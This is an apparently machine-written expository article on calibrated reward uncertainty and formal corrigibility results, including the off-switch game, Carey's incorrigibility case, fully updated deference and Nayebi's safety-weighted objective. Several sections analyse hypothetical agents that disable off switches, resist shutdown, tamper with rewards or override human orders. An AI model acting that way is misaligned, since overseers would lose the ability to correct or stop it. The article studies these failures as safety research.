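# Calibrated reward uncertainty in deep networks for Bayesian agent designs

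## Reward uncertainty, posteriors and calibration

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Reinforcement learning represents the goal as a reward, a number that scores the agent's actions, and trains the agent to collect more of it. Under reward uncertainty, the agent has a probability distribution over what the true reward might be instead of a single estimate. Several designs for safe agents use such a distribution, because an agent that is unsure of its goal has reason to ask questions, hold back, or let a person stop it. The proofs behind these designs generally assume the distribution is correct. Most modern agents use deep neural networks, which only approximate such a distribution, and it is an open question how good the approximation has to be.

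### Why designers learn a reward

It is unclear what function of its sensor readings should reward a robot for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) use this example to argue that a simple hand-written substitute often produces behaviour that scores well but satisfies no one. People can recognise a good result, such as a clean table, so the researchers showed them pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. One network fitted a reward to the answers while another learned to act on that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

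In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a research programme that separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They assume that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They hope that a correct reward would remove a whole class of faults, including an agent's incentive to prevent people from switching it off. This depends heavily on the reward being correct, and reward uncertainty is one way to reduce that dependence.

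### From comparisons to a reward model

To get a reward out of comparisons, designers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which makes the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output about a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model, a network that scores outputs for quality, to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

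Predicted choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of them, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward scale. This doesn't affect the ranking of two answers, but it matters for an agent that has to decide whether to act at all, because people's choices between A and B don't show whether either is better than doing nothing, unless doing nothing was among the options.

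Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. Engineers train a model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons of answers, and fit a reward model to them. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This last stage normally carries a brake:

objective = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

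Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)), measures how far the distribution P has moved from Q. If the old model gave two answers equal chances and the new one gives the first answer a 90% chance, the divergence is about 0.37. With β = 1, the change improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.37.

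Training includes a KL penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for answer quality. Lambert writes that when training goes too far, the reward model's score usually keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. He considers this over-optimisation unavoidable as long as the training signal is itself a learned model. But the KL penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so it penalises a move towards answers that resemble thousands of judged examples as much as an equally large move towards answers unlike any that people have judged.

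Reward uncertainty would supply that missing distinction. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating it, criticizes standard reward models for giving each answer a single score and ignoring the uncertainty that comes from limited comparison data. An uncertainty-aware reward model adds a lower and an upper bound to each score.

### A Bayesian update by hand

The ideal form of such uncertainty is a posterior: the probabilities that an agent assigns to hypotheses after updating its starting probabilities, the prior, on data. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

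P(H | data) = P(data | H) · P(H) / P(data)

The denominator is the sum of P(data | H) · P(H) over every hypothesis, and it makes the results add up to one.

Suppose a writing assistant assigns 50% probability to each of two reward hypotheses. Under one, its user cares mostly about brevity, and under the other, the user leans towards detail. The user sees a short draft and a long one and picks the short one, a choice with probability 0.8 under the brevity hypothesis and 0.4 under the detail hypothesis. (In Bradley-Terry terms, the short draft's reward is 1.39 higher than the long one's under the first hypothesis and 0.41 lower under the second.) Multiplying each prior by the probability of the choice gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for brevity and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for detail. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives a posterior of two thirds for brevity and one third for detail.

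If the user picks the short draft again, the same steps give a posterior of 80% and 20%. If the user instead picks the long draft, whose probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, the posterior becomes 40% and 60%.

The denominator in Bayes' rule has one term for each hypothesis, and in a neural network every possible setting of the weights is a hypothesis. Osband, Wen and colleagues note in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) that exact computation becomes intractable even for small networks, which is why researchers use approximations such as ensembles and Bayesian neural networks.

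### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

After the first choice, the assistant is uncertain in two ways. It does not know which hypothesis is true, which is epistemic uncertainty and could be reduced with more data. Even if it knew, it could not be certain which draft the user would pick next, because the user's choices vary. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the standard introduction in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and attribute the growing interest in the distinction partly to safety requirements.

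A popular formula splits total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for an even chance between two. The total is the entropy of the agent's averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies under each hypothesis, and the epistemic part is the remainder. For the assistant, the averaged chance of another short choice is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. The average entropy under the two hypotheses is 0.805 bits, which leaves 0.113 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Almost nine tenths of the uncertainty about the next choice is therefore aleatoric, but the assistant still gives a probability of 1/3 to being wrong about what its user wants. An agent can predict the next comparison almost as well as possible while remaining quite unsure of the goal.

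The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating both, treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only for a given description of the problem, since measuring an extra feature can reduce it. For example, if the assistant learned that the user reads on a phone in the morning and at a desk in the afternoon, some of the apparent randomness would disappear. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, objecting that researchers use the same two words for several different quantities. With finite data, the epistemic term above is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and it can be a poor one.

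### Calibration and its error measure

Beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, so they need to be checked against outcomes. A network is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. About 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct, and the match has to hold at every other confidence level.

Testers cannot check every level with a finite sample, so they sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used as their main measure, is the weighted average gap:

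ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions of whether a picture shows a cat, a dog or a toad, with five bins of equal width. Two bins stay empty, and the other three hold the following:

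| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of about 0.104. Sorting the same nine predictions into ten bins, each including its upper edge, raises the ECE to about 0.176, although the network is unchanged.

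*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the measure's value also falls as the number of test points grows, even when the true calibration stays fixed. Scores are therefore hard to compare between studies with test sets of different sizes. It is still the most common calibration measure, including for language models, according to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). For reward models, testers apply it to the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another.

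A model can also get a perfect ECE without distinguishing between inputs. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero.

### Two coins

Calibration of single predictions has a deeper blind spot. Suppose one coin is fair, and another always lands the same way, but nobody has yet seen which way. The right forecast for the next toss is 50% heads in both cases. Both forecasts are calibrated as well, since over many coins of either type half of the first tosses come up heads. The difference appears only in a joint prediction, a probability for several outcomes together:

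| Two tosses | Fair coin | Coin that always lands the same way |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| heads, tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

By Bayes' rule, seeing one head leaves the forecast for the fair coin at 50% and moves the forecast for the other coin to 100%. The entropy formula also separates the two coins. Before the toss, each has 1 bit of total uncertainty, which is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the other. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who cares only about a single toss, as *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) observes.

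Osband and colleagues make the same point with a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with equal probability. People may really be split over the drawing, or the network may have seen too few examples and would settle on one label with more. A conventional network can't indicate which is the case, because multiplying its single predictions together always gives the joint probabilities in the fair coin's column.

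An agent that should ask for help needs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, the part that more information could reduce. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does later. An agent that treats every 50% estimate as pure chance will assign no value to a human's answer, even when it knows very little.

### When the data or the hypotheses mislead

Testers usually measure calibration on data similar to the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives in use. Lambert describes a model that learned to navigate city streets by imitating examples that used "north" and "east". When directions used "left" and "right" instead, the share of steps it chose correctly fell from 80.8% before this training to 1.3% after it. RLHF itself causes a shift, because reinforcement learning moves the language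 model away from the answers that people compared to train the reward model.

Misspecification is a separate problem, in which the truth lies outside the hypotheses considered or the assumed link between data and truth is wrong. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fitting a straight line to nonlinear data. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate as a third kind of uncertainty, alongside epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A posterior does not capture this third kind because it only divides probability among the hypotheses considered.

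Bayes' rule can produce great confidence in a false hypothesis when the true one is not among those considered. Suppose the assistant's user picks the short draft 60% of the time, but the only hypotheses are 80% and 40%. If the short draft wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the posterior odds are about 17 billion to one for the 40% hypothesis. If it wins 620, they are more than 200,000 to one for the 80% hypothesis. Ordinary chance could produce either result, and in both cases the assistant calculates correctly but becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis.

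The link can also fail. People sometimes slip even when one option is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Preferences can also be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times out of three, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the Bradley-Terry model cannot capture the preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on which outputs went into the comparisons. In this example, A scores above C if the sample is mostly A and B, but C scores above A if it is mostly C and A.

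### Three designs that start from a posterior

Deference means letting a human decide, including whether to switch the agent off, because the human's decision is evidence about a reward the agent is unsure of. Pessimism means judging each action by its worst value under any hypothesis the agent still considers plausible, or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true, so its uncertainty leads it to explore.

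## Proofs that an uncertain agent accepts being switched off

The case for deference starts from a model in which two players share a goal that only one of them knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined this model, now usually called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### The assistance game

A human and a robot, meaning any autonomous system, act in the same world one step at a time. The game has these parts:

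- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) for each state and pair of actions, where θ stands for what the human wants
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

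The human sees θ and the robot does not, but both receive the same reward, so the robot has no separate goal. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it fetches some for the owner but doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. Under these strategies, everything the robot has learned about the human affects its choices only through that posterior, so errors in the posterior also affect those choices.

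In one example, a human does better by teaching a robot about their preferences than by behaving as if the robot weren't there. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips. Suppose the human does this, and the robot starts with a uniform prior and assumes that the human is behaving as if alone. The robot then infers only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, for a total reward of about 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total reward of 51.

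Once the robot works alone, it can learn nothing more, so only the mean of its posterior over θ matters. It makes 90 paperclips whether it is certain that θ is 0.75 or thinks every value from 0.5 to 1 equally likely. Uncertainty about the reward changes behaviour only while the robot can get more information, which a human who can switch it off can provide.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the smallest version of this situation, in which a robot has one possible action and one off switch. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative and the robot has only a probability distribution for it. Doing nothing is worth 0.

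| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human allows the action | Payoff if the human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Disable the switch and act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A human who judges correctly allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting earns max(U, 0). A robot that decides alone can earn only E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, where E stands for the average over its beliefs. The gain from deferring is the difference:

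Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain can't be negative. For every value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The gain is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the average value in those cases is 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, because Rob avoids the bookings that would be bad for Alice.

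The proof depends on Alice's answer carrying information about U. If her answer were unrelated to U, waiting for it would only cancel some bookings at random, and Rob would do better to choose between booking and doing nothing.

### What miscalibration costs

The proof takes the robot's distribution as given, and averages over it as if it were correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for deference: calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human, and no other source of the information that the human provides. The effect of dropping calibration is easiest to see with a normal distribution. If the robot's belief about U has a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is:

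Δ = σ · φ(μ/σ) − μ · Φ(−μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. In the following table, the mean stays at 10 and only the robot's confidence varies.

| Standard deviation in the robot's belief | Chance of harm, as the robot sees it | Gain from asking, as the robot sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 45% | 27.2 |
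| 20 | 31% | 3.96 |
| 10.7 | 17% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.04 |

Suppose that 20 is the correct standard deviation. If asking took no human attention, even the overconfident robot in the last row would ask, because the gain of 0.04 is positive. But asking does take attention. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) describe a household robot that asks for approval before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate, which would make it safe but practically useless. They conclude that an optimal robot will sometimes act without asking.

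If each question reduces the payoff by 1, the calibrated robot asks and gets an average net payoff of 12.96. The overconfident robot acts without asking and gets an average of 10. It expects about a 2% chance of causing harm but causes harm about 31% of the time, with an average loss of 12.8 in those cases. Its average estimate of the action's value is exactly right, so a test of only the reward model's mean error would not detect the overconfidence.

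A robot that is too uncertain also does badly. The robot in the first row would give up 15 in payoff to ask a question that is actually worth 3.96, and would end up with less than if it had done nothing. In simulations of a similar game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the average payoff was highest when the robot's standard deviation matched the correct posterior. Raising the standard deviation further strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the payoff, which fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

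The posterior has to be more accurate when asking a question reduces the reward more. If asking reduces the reward by 1, the robot makes the right choice as long as its standard deviation is above 10.7, so it can safely understate its uncertainty by almost half. If asking reduces the reward by 3, the threshold rises to about 17, and understating the uncertainty by 15% is enough to make the robot act without asking.

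### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes press the switch for no good reason, or fail to press it when they should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, who allows the action with probability:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

This is the logistic rule of the Bradley-Terry model, applied to a choice between the action and doing nothing. When β is close to 0 the human almost never errs, and when it is very large the human is tossing a coin. For a normal belief, the gain from deferring becomes:

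Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's real value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the value the robot would lose if those overrulings were random. The first is the value it gains because they depend on the action's real value. This gain shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and a robot that is certain of U defers only to a human who never errs.

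Sometimes this is the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the robot's own confidence determines how much human error it will tolerate. In the first hotel example, Rob still prefers to ask if Alice gives the wrong answer up to about 31% of the time. Neth also considers a Rob who thinks that the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5, so an error rate of only about 1.2% is enough to make Rob book without asking. If his confidence is misplaced, even a slight doubt about Alice's reliability makes him skip the question that could have caught his mistake.

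Neth distinguishes listening from deferring. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for himself, he would never lose by listening. With a 2% error rate, though, he would book regardless of her answer. So the incentive to collect human feedback is more robust than the incentive to obey it. Neth also argues that the possibility of misleading answers defeats the purpose of the design. The design was attractive because designers can't write down the right reward and wouldn't have to. Now they have to write down a good prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

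Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis in *Should Robots be Obedient?* to a human who gives a series of orders. The robot can obey each order, or infer θ from all the orders so far and do what it thinks best. They proved that a robot with the correct posterior does at least as well as one that always obeys, and that always obeying is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. With an imperfect human, the robot gradually learns to follow only the orders that are right. In this theory, a good assistant therefore sometimes disobeys, and the safety of doing so depends on whether it correctly identifies which orders are mistakes.

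### Agents that avoid information

Neth's other reason for doubt concerns the robot's own reasoning. The off-switch proof is closely related to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of free information. An agent that learns before acting can pick the best action for each thing it might learn, which on average is at least as good as picking one action now. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.

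Some designers might drop the first assumption because they prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probability when there is little evidence. Both kinds of agent sometimes turn down free information, for example because it might mislead them.

The assumption about updating matters more for neural networks. Exact updating is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general, and even approximating it is NP-hard. A real agent will at best come close to Bayes' rule, and a capable one would presumably know this about itself. Neth shows elsewhere that an agent with any doubt about its own updating will, in some situation, maximise expected utility by refusing free information. The proof shows that such situations exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. Neth argues that even if they are rare, a single failure to defer could be irreversible.

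### Missing features and wrong signs

In the examples so far the robot's hypotheses include the truth, but Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose hypotheses did not. Each of ten actions had ten features, the reward was a weighted sum of the features, and the robot had to infer the weights. Robots that tracked extra features with no effect on the reward obeyed more often than a robot with the correct model, and still eventually reached the best possible performance. Robots that lacked features that did matter obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order.

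For example, suppose a robot judges cleaning plans by two features, and three plans score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No weights make the middle plan the best. If the human orders it because the third plan would break a vase, a robot with no feature for vases can only conclude that the human has made a mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards models with too many features.

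They also found that the full posterior can do worse than a cruder method when the robot is wrong about β, the human's error rate. A robot that uses the single most likely set of weights is unaffected, because a wrong β scales all the estimated weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A robot that uses the mean of its posterior can change its choices, because β determines how much the orders count against the prior. The cruder robot also follows the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one, which the Bayesian robot may not do.

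A robot can test whether its model is missing features by obeying for a trial period (ten orders in the simulation). For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if its model had been given that order alone. If the share it would have obeyed is well below 100%, the model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

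*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case that this test would miss. A robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action sees the human choose that action every time, so it scores its model as perfect and then performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores every later instruction to shut down.

Carey's main scenario involves a mistake in the code. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer has reversed a sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. This robot has the right probabilities for θ but doesn't allow for the error in its code. The risky action looks better to it than the safe one for both values of θ, so no order can change its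 choice and it has no reason to accept being switched off. In the 5% of games where the error coincides with θ = 1, the human loses 50. This takes 2.5 off the game's average value, which is more than all the other cases add.

The obvious fixes are fragile. If designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the human can order the safe action, shut down any robot that disobeys and get 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the states in which the switch works will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes robots without faults shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its expected reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module whose code people can verify, since exact reasoning over every possible reward is intractable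 and some error elsewhere is likely.

### Private information

Deference can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases in which the human and the assistant each know something that the other doesn't. In one example an assistant has some code that will delete files on the human's computer. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

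| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The pair does better, earning 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Both players are rational and have correct beliefs, yet the best strategy has the assistant act without asking half the time.

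Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these cases, giving the human more information or the assistant less can reduce deference, and so can letting the two exchange short messages. Extra information or communication never lowers the best payoff the pair can achieve, so a designer could not tell from performance alone that deference had fallen.

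In the off-switch case of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), where questions are penalized, the best policy is for the assistant to ask only when its private signal is bad. The human can then infer from being asked that the signal is bad.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) replace the assumed belief with one the robot learns. The human first sends a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot fits a Gaussian process to them, a standard statistical model that produces a distribution over functions, and then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or ask. They confirm that the robot has no reason to preserve its off switch unless it is uncertain about the human's utility, and that the human gains nothing by lying in the comparisons.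 They also cover people who find some options impossible to rank. This is closer to practice than a belief the theorist writes down, but a Gaussian process represents its uncertainty explicitly, and their formulas approximate the lopsided true posterior with a symmetrical one.

### Fully updated deference

Most of these models cover only one decision. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. If the game had a single round, the robot would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the other action in the next. They restore compliance by letting the human also answer "wait", so that a shutdown command means that no available action is worth taking. They note that the robots in their examples mostly fail by pausing to learn more, and are unlikely to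 carry out the rejected plan.

Staying on to learn more raises a general problem that critics call fully updated deference. An uncertain agent defers because the human knows something about the reward that it doesn't, so once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can learn and then act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem in which a robot with other sources of information may disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide.

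In the hotel example, suppose Rob can work out Alice's exact preferences from her past reviews. Deciding alone is then worth 18, the same as asking her. If Alice gives the wrong answer even 1% of the time, asking is worth 17.74, so Rob has a reason not to ask.

Making human behaviour uninformative doesn't solve this problem, because the agent's deference depends on that behaviour being informative. Uncertainty that can't be resolved doesn't help either, because the agent then averages over its remaining hypotheses about the reward and treats the result as a fixed goal.

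Defenders of reward uncertainty answer that this resistance isn't always bad. If the agent's prior gave the true reward some probability and the agent has learned correctly, switching it off would leave humans worse off by their own standards. The resistance does harm only when the prior excludes the true reward or the agent misreads human behaviour. On this view, the objection is about misspecification and the difficulty of training agents to keep accurate beliefs when developers mostly select for the ability to complete tasks.

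The critics reply that this concedes their argument. They wanted agents to accept shutdown as protection in case nobody can write a learning procedure that ends up with the right values, however much data it receives. Reward uncertainty offers no protection in that case, because the agent becomes confident in the wrong answer, as the writing assistant did when neither of its hypotheses was true. The remaining dispute is about timing. If agents will still have much to learn for a long time, or if the study of human decision-making keeps up with AI, the agents' uncertainty could be useful in the meantime.

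### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from five criteria that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015, instead of expecting deference to emerge from uncertainty. Under these criteria, an agent should shut down when asked, not prevent shutdown, not cause its own shutdown, pass these properties on to any agents it creates, and otherwise pursue its task.

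Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements in every environment with certain features. These environments have an off action that earns 0 forever, a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward, and catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores as positive. An agent that maximises its total reward resists shutdown whenever it expects more than 0 from continuing, tampers whenever it can, and passes through a catastrophic state if a valuable resource lies beyond it.

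The result covers a wide range of agents, but it partly depends on how the agent treats tampering. A robot in an assistance game maximises the human's actual reward, and rewriting its own reward signal wouldn't increase that. The step about shutdown still applies to such a robot if its prior is wrong.

Nayebi's remedy is to split the objective into five separate scores and add them up with weights that fall steeply:

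1. deference, which is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

For example, suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the weights are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1. An agent that acts alone loses 20 points on deference and can gain at most 10 + 4 + 2 = 16 points on truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined. Waiting is therefore better by at least 4 points whatever the agent believes about the human's wishes, so the design needs no reward uncertainty and even an overconfident agent would wait. Deference alone doesn't make the agent beneficial, because a perfectly deferential agent will carry out harmful plans if the human approves everything. Nayebi's proof of net benefit assumes a human who stops any action that looks worse than doing nothing.

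The argument doesn't require calibrated uncertainty, but it still depends on how accurate the agent's scores are, because the agent has to learn them from data. Nayebi bounds the chance of a safety failure in one step by C · (ε_ctrl + 4 · ε_model), where ε_ctrl measures how far the agent falls short of the best plan, ε_model is the error in the learned total score, and C depends on the weights. With the weights above, and no reversibility penalty smaller than 1, C equals 1. A perfect planner with a model error of 0.01 then has at most a 4% chance of failure per step, but at an error of 0.25 the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The abstract describes the model error as mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over every possible history, which tests on sampled data can't establish for a neural network.

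The guarantee for many steps is narrower still, because it requires the safety margins to exceed anything the agent could gain later by misbehaving now. Nayebi notes that when the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more, raising the weight on deference can't achieve this and designers would have to clip rewards as well. The margin on irreversible effects sets a stricter limit. It is at most the fourth weight, while the possible later gain is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight, so without clipping the conditions hold only for γ below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for about 1% of an immediate one.

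## Proofs that a pessimistic agent avoids harm

A pessimistic agent has to reject bad plans itself, whereas an agent that defers relies on a human to recognise them. The pessimistic agent judges each plan by its worst value under any plausible hypothesis. Here the hypotheses are world models, which give the probability of each observation and reward after each action. Several proofs show that such an agent avoids harm, and nearly all assume that one of its world models is true.

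### The worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Its list of world models can be infinite, as long as someone could number the entries, and every model starts with a prior weight above zero. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
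2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β.
3. It calculates each plan's expected reward under every model in this set and treats the lowest figure as the plan's value.
4. It follows the plan with the highest value, or asks a mentor to choose the action.

For example, suppose an agent runs a water pump and could raise the pressure above any level that anyone has tried. Normal pressure earns 0.5. High pressure earns 0.9 if the pipes hold and 0 if they burst. The agent has three world models:

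| World model | Posterior weight | Chance of a burst at high pressure | Value of high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pipes | 70% | 1% | 0.891 |
| Worn pipes | 25% | 4% | 0.864 |
| Cracked pipe | 5% | 60% | 0.36 |

Averaged over the posterior, high pressure is worth about 0.86, so an agent that maximises expected reward raises the pressure. The pessimistic agent does the same if β is 90%, because the top two models already hold 95% of the weight and high pressure is still worth 0.864 under the worse of them. If β is 96%, the set also includes the cracked-pipe model, so the worst-case value of high pressure falls to 0.36 and the agent keeps the pressure normal. If the pipe really is cracked, the true model is in the set, so the agent avoids a 60% chance of a burst despite giving that model a weight of only 5%.

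### The mentor

A pessimistic agent avoids anything untried, so on its own it would learn little. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that the designers already trust. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It asks when that reward exceeds the value of its own best plan by more than a random margin, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

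Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Neither result bounds how long this takes. Guarantees on total lost reward are impossible in fully general environments, because some contain traps from which the agent cannot recover.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

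### Events that have never happened

The safety theorem covers any event that a program could detect within set limits on time and memory. If the event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it. Designers don't have to define the event or even think of it.

The proof pairs the true world model with a second model that makes identical predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Because their predictions match, the ratio of their weights stays fixed until the event. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the agent's set of models. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or asks the mentor.

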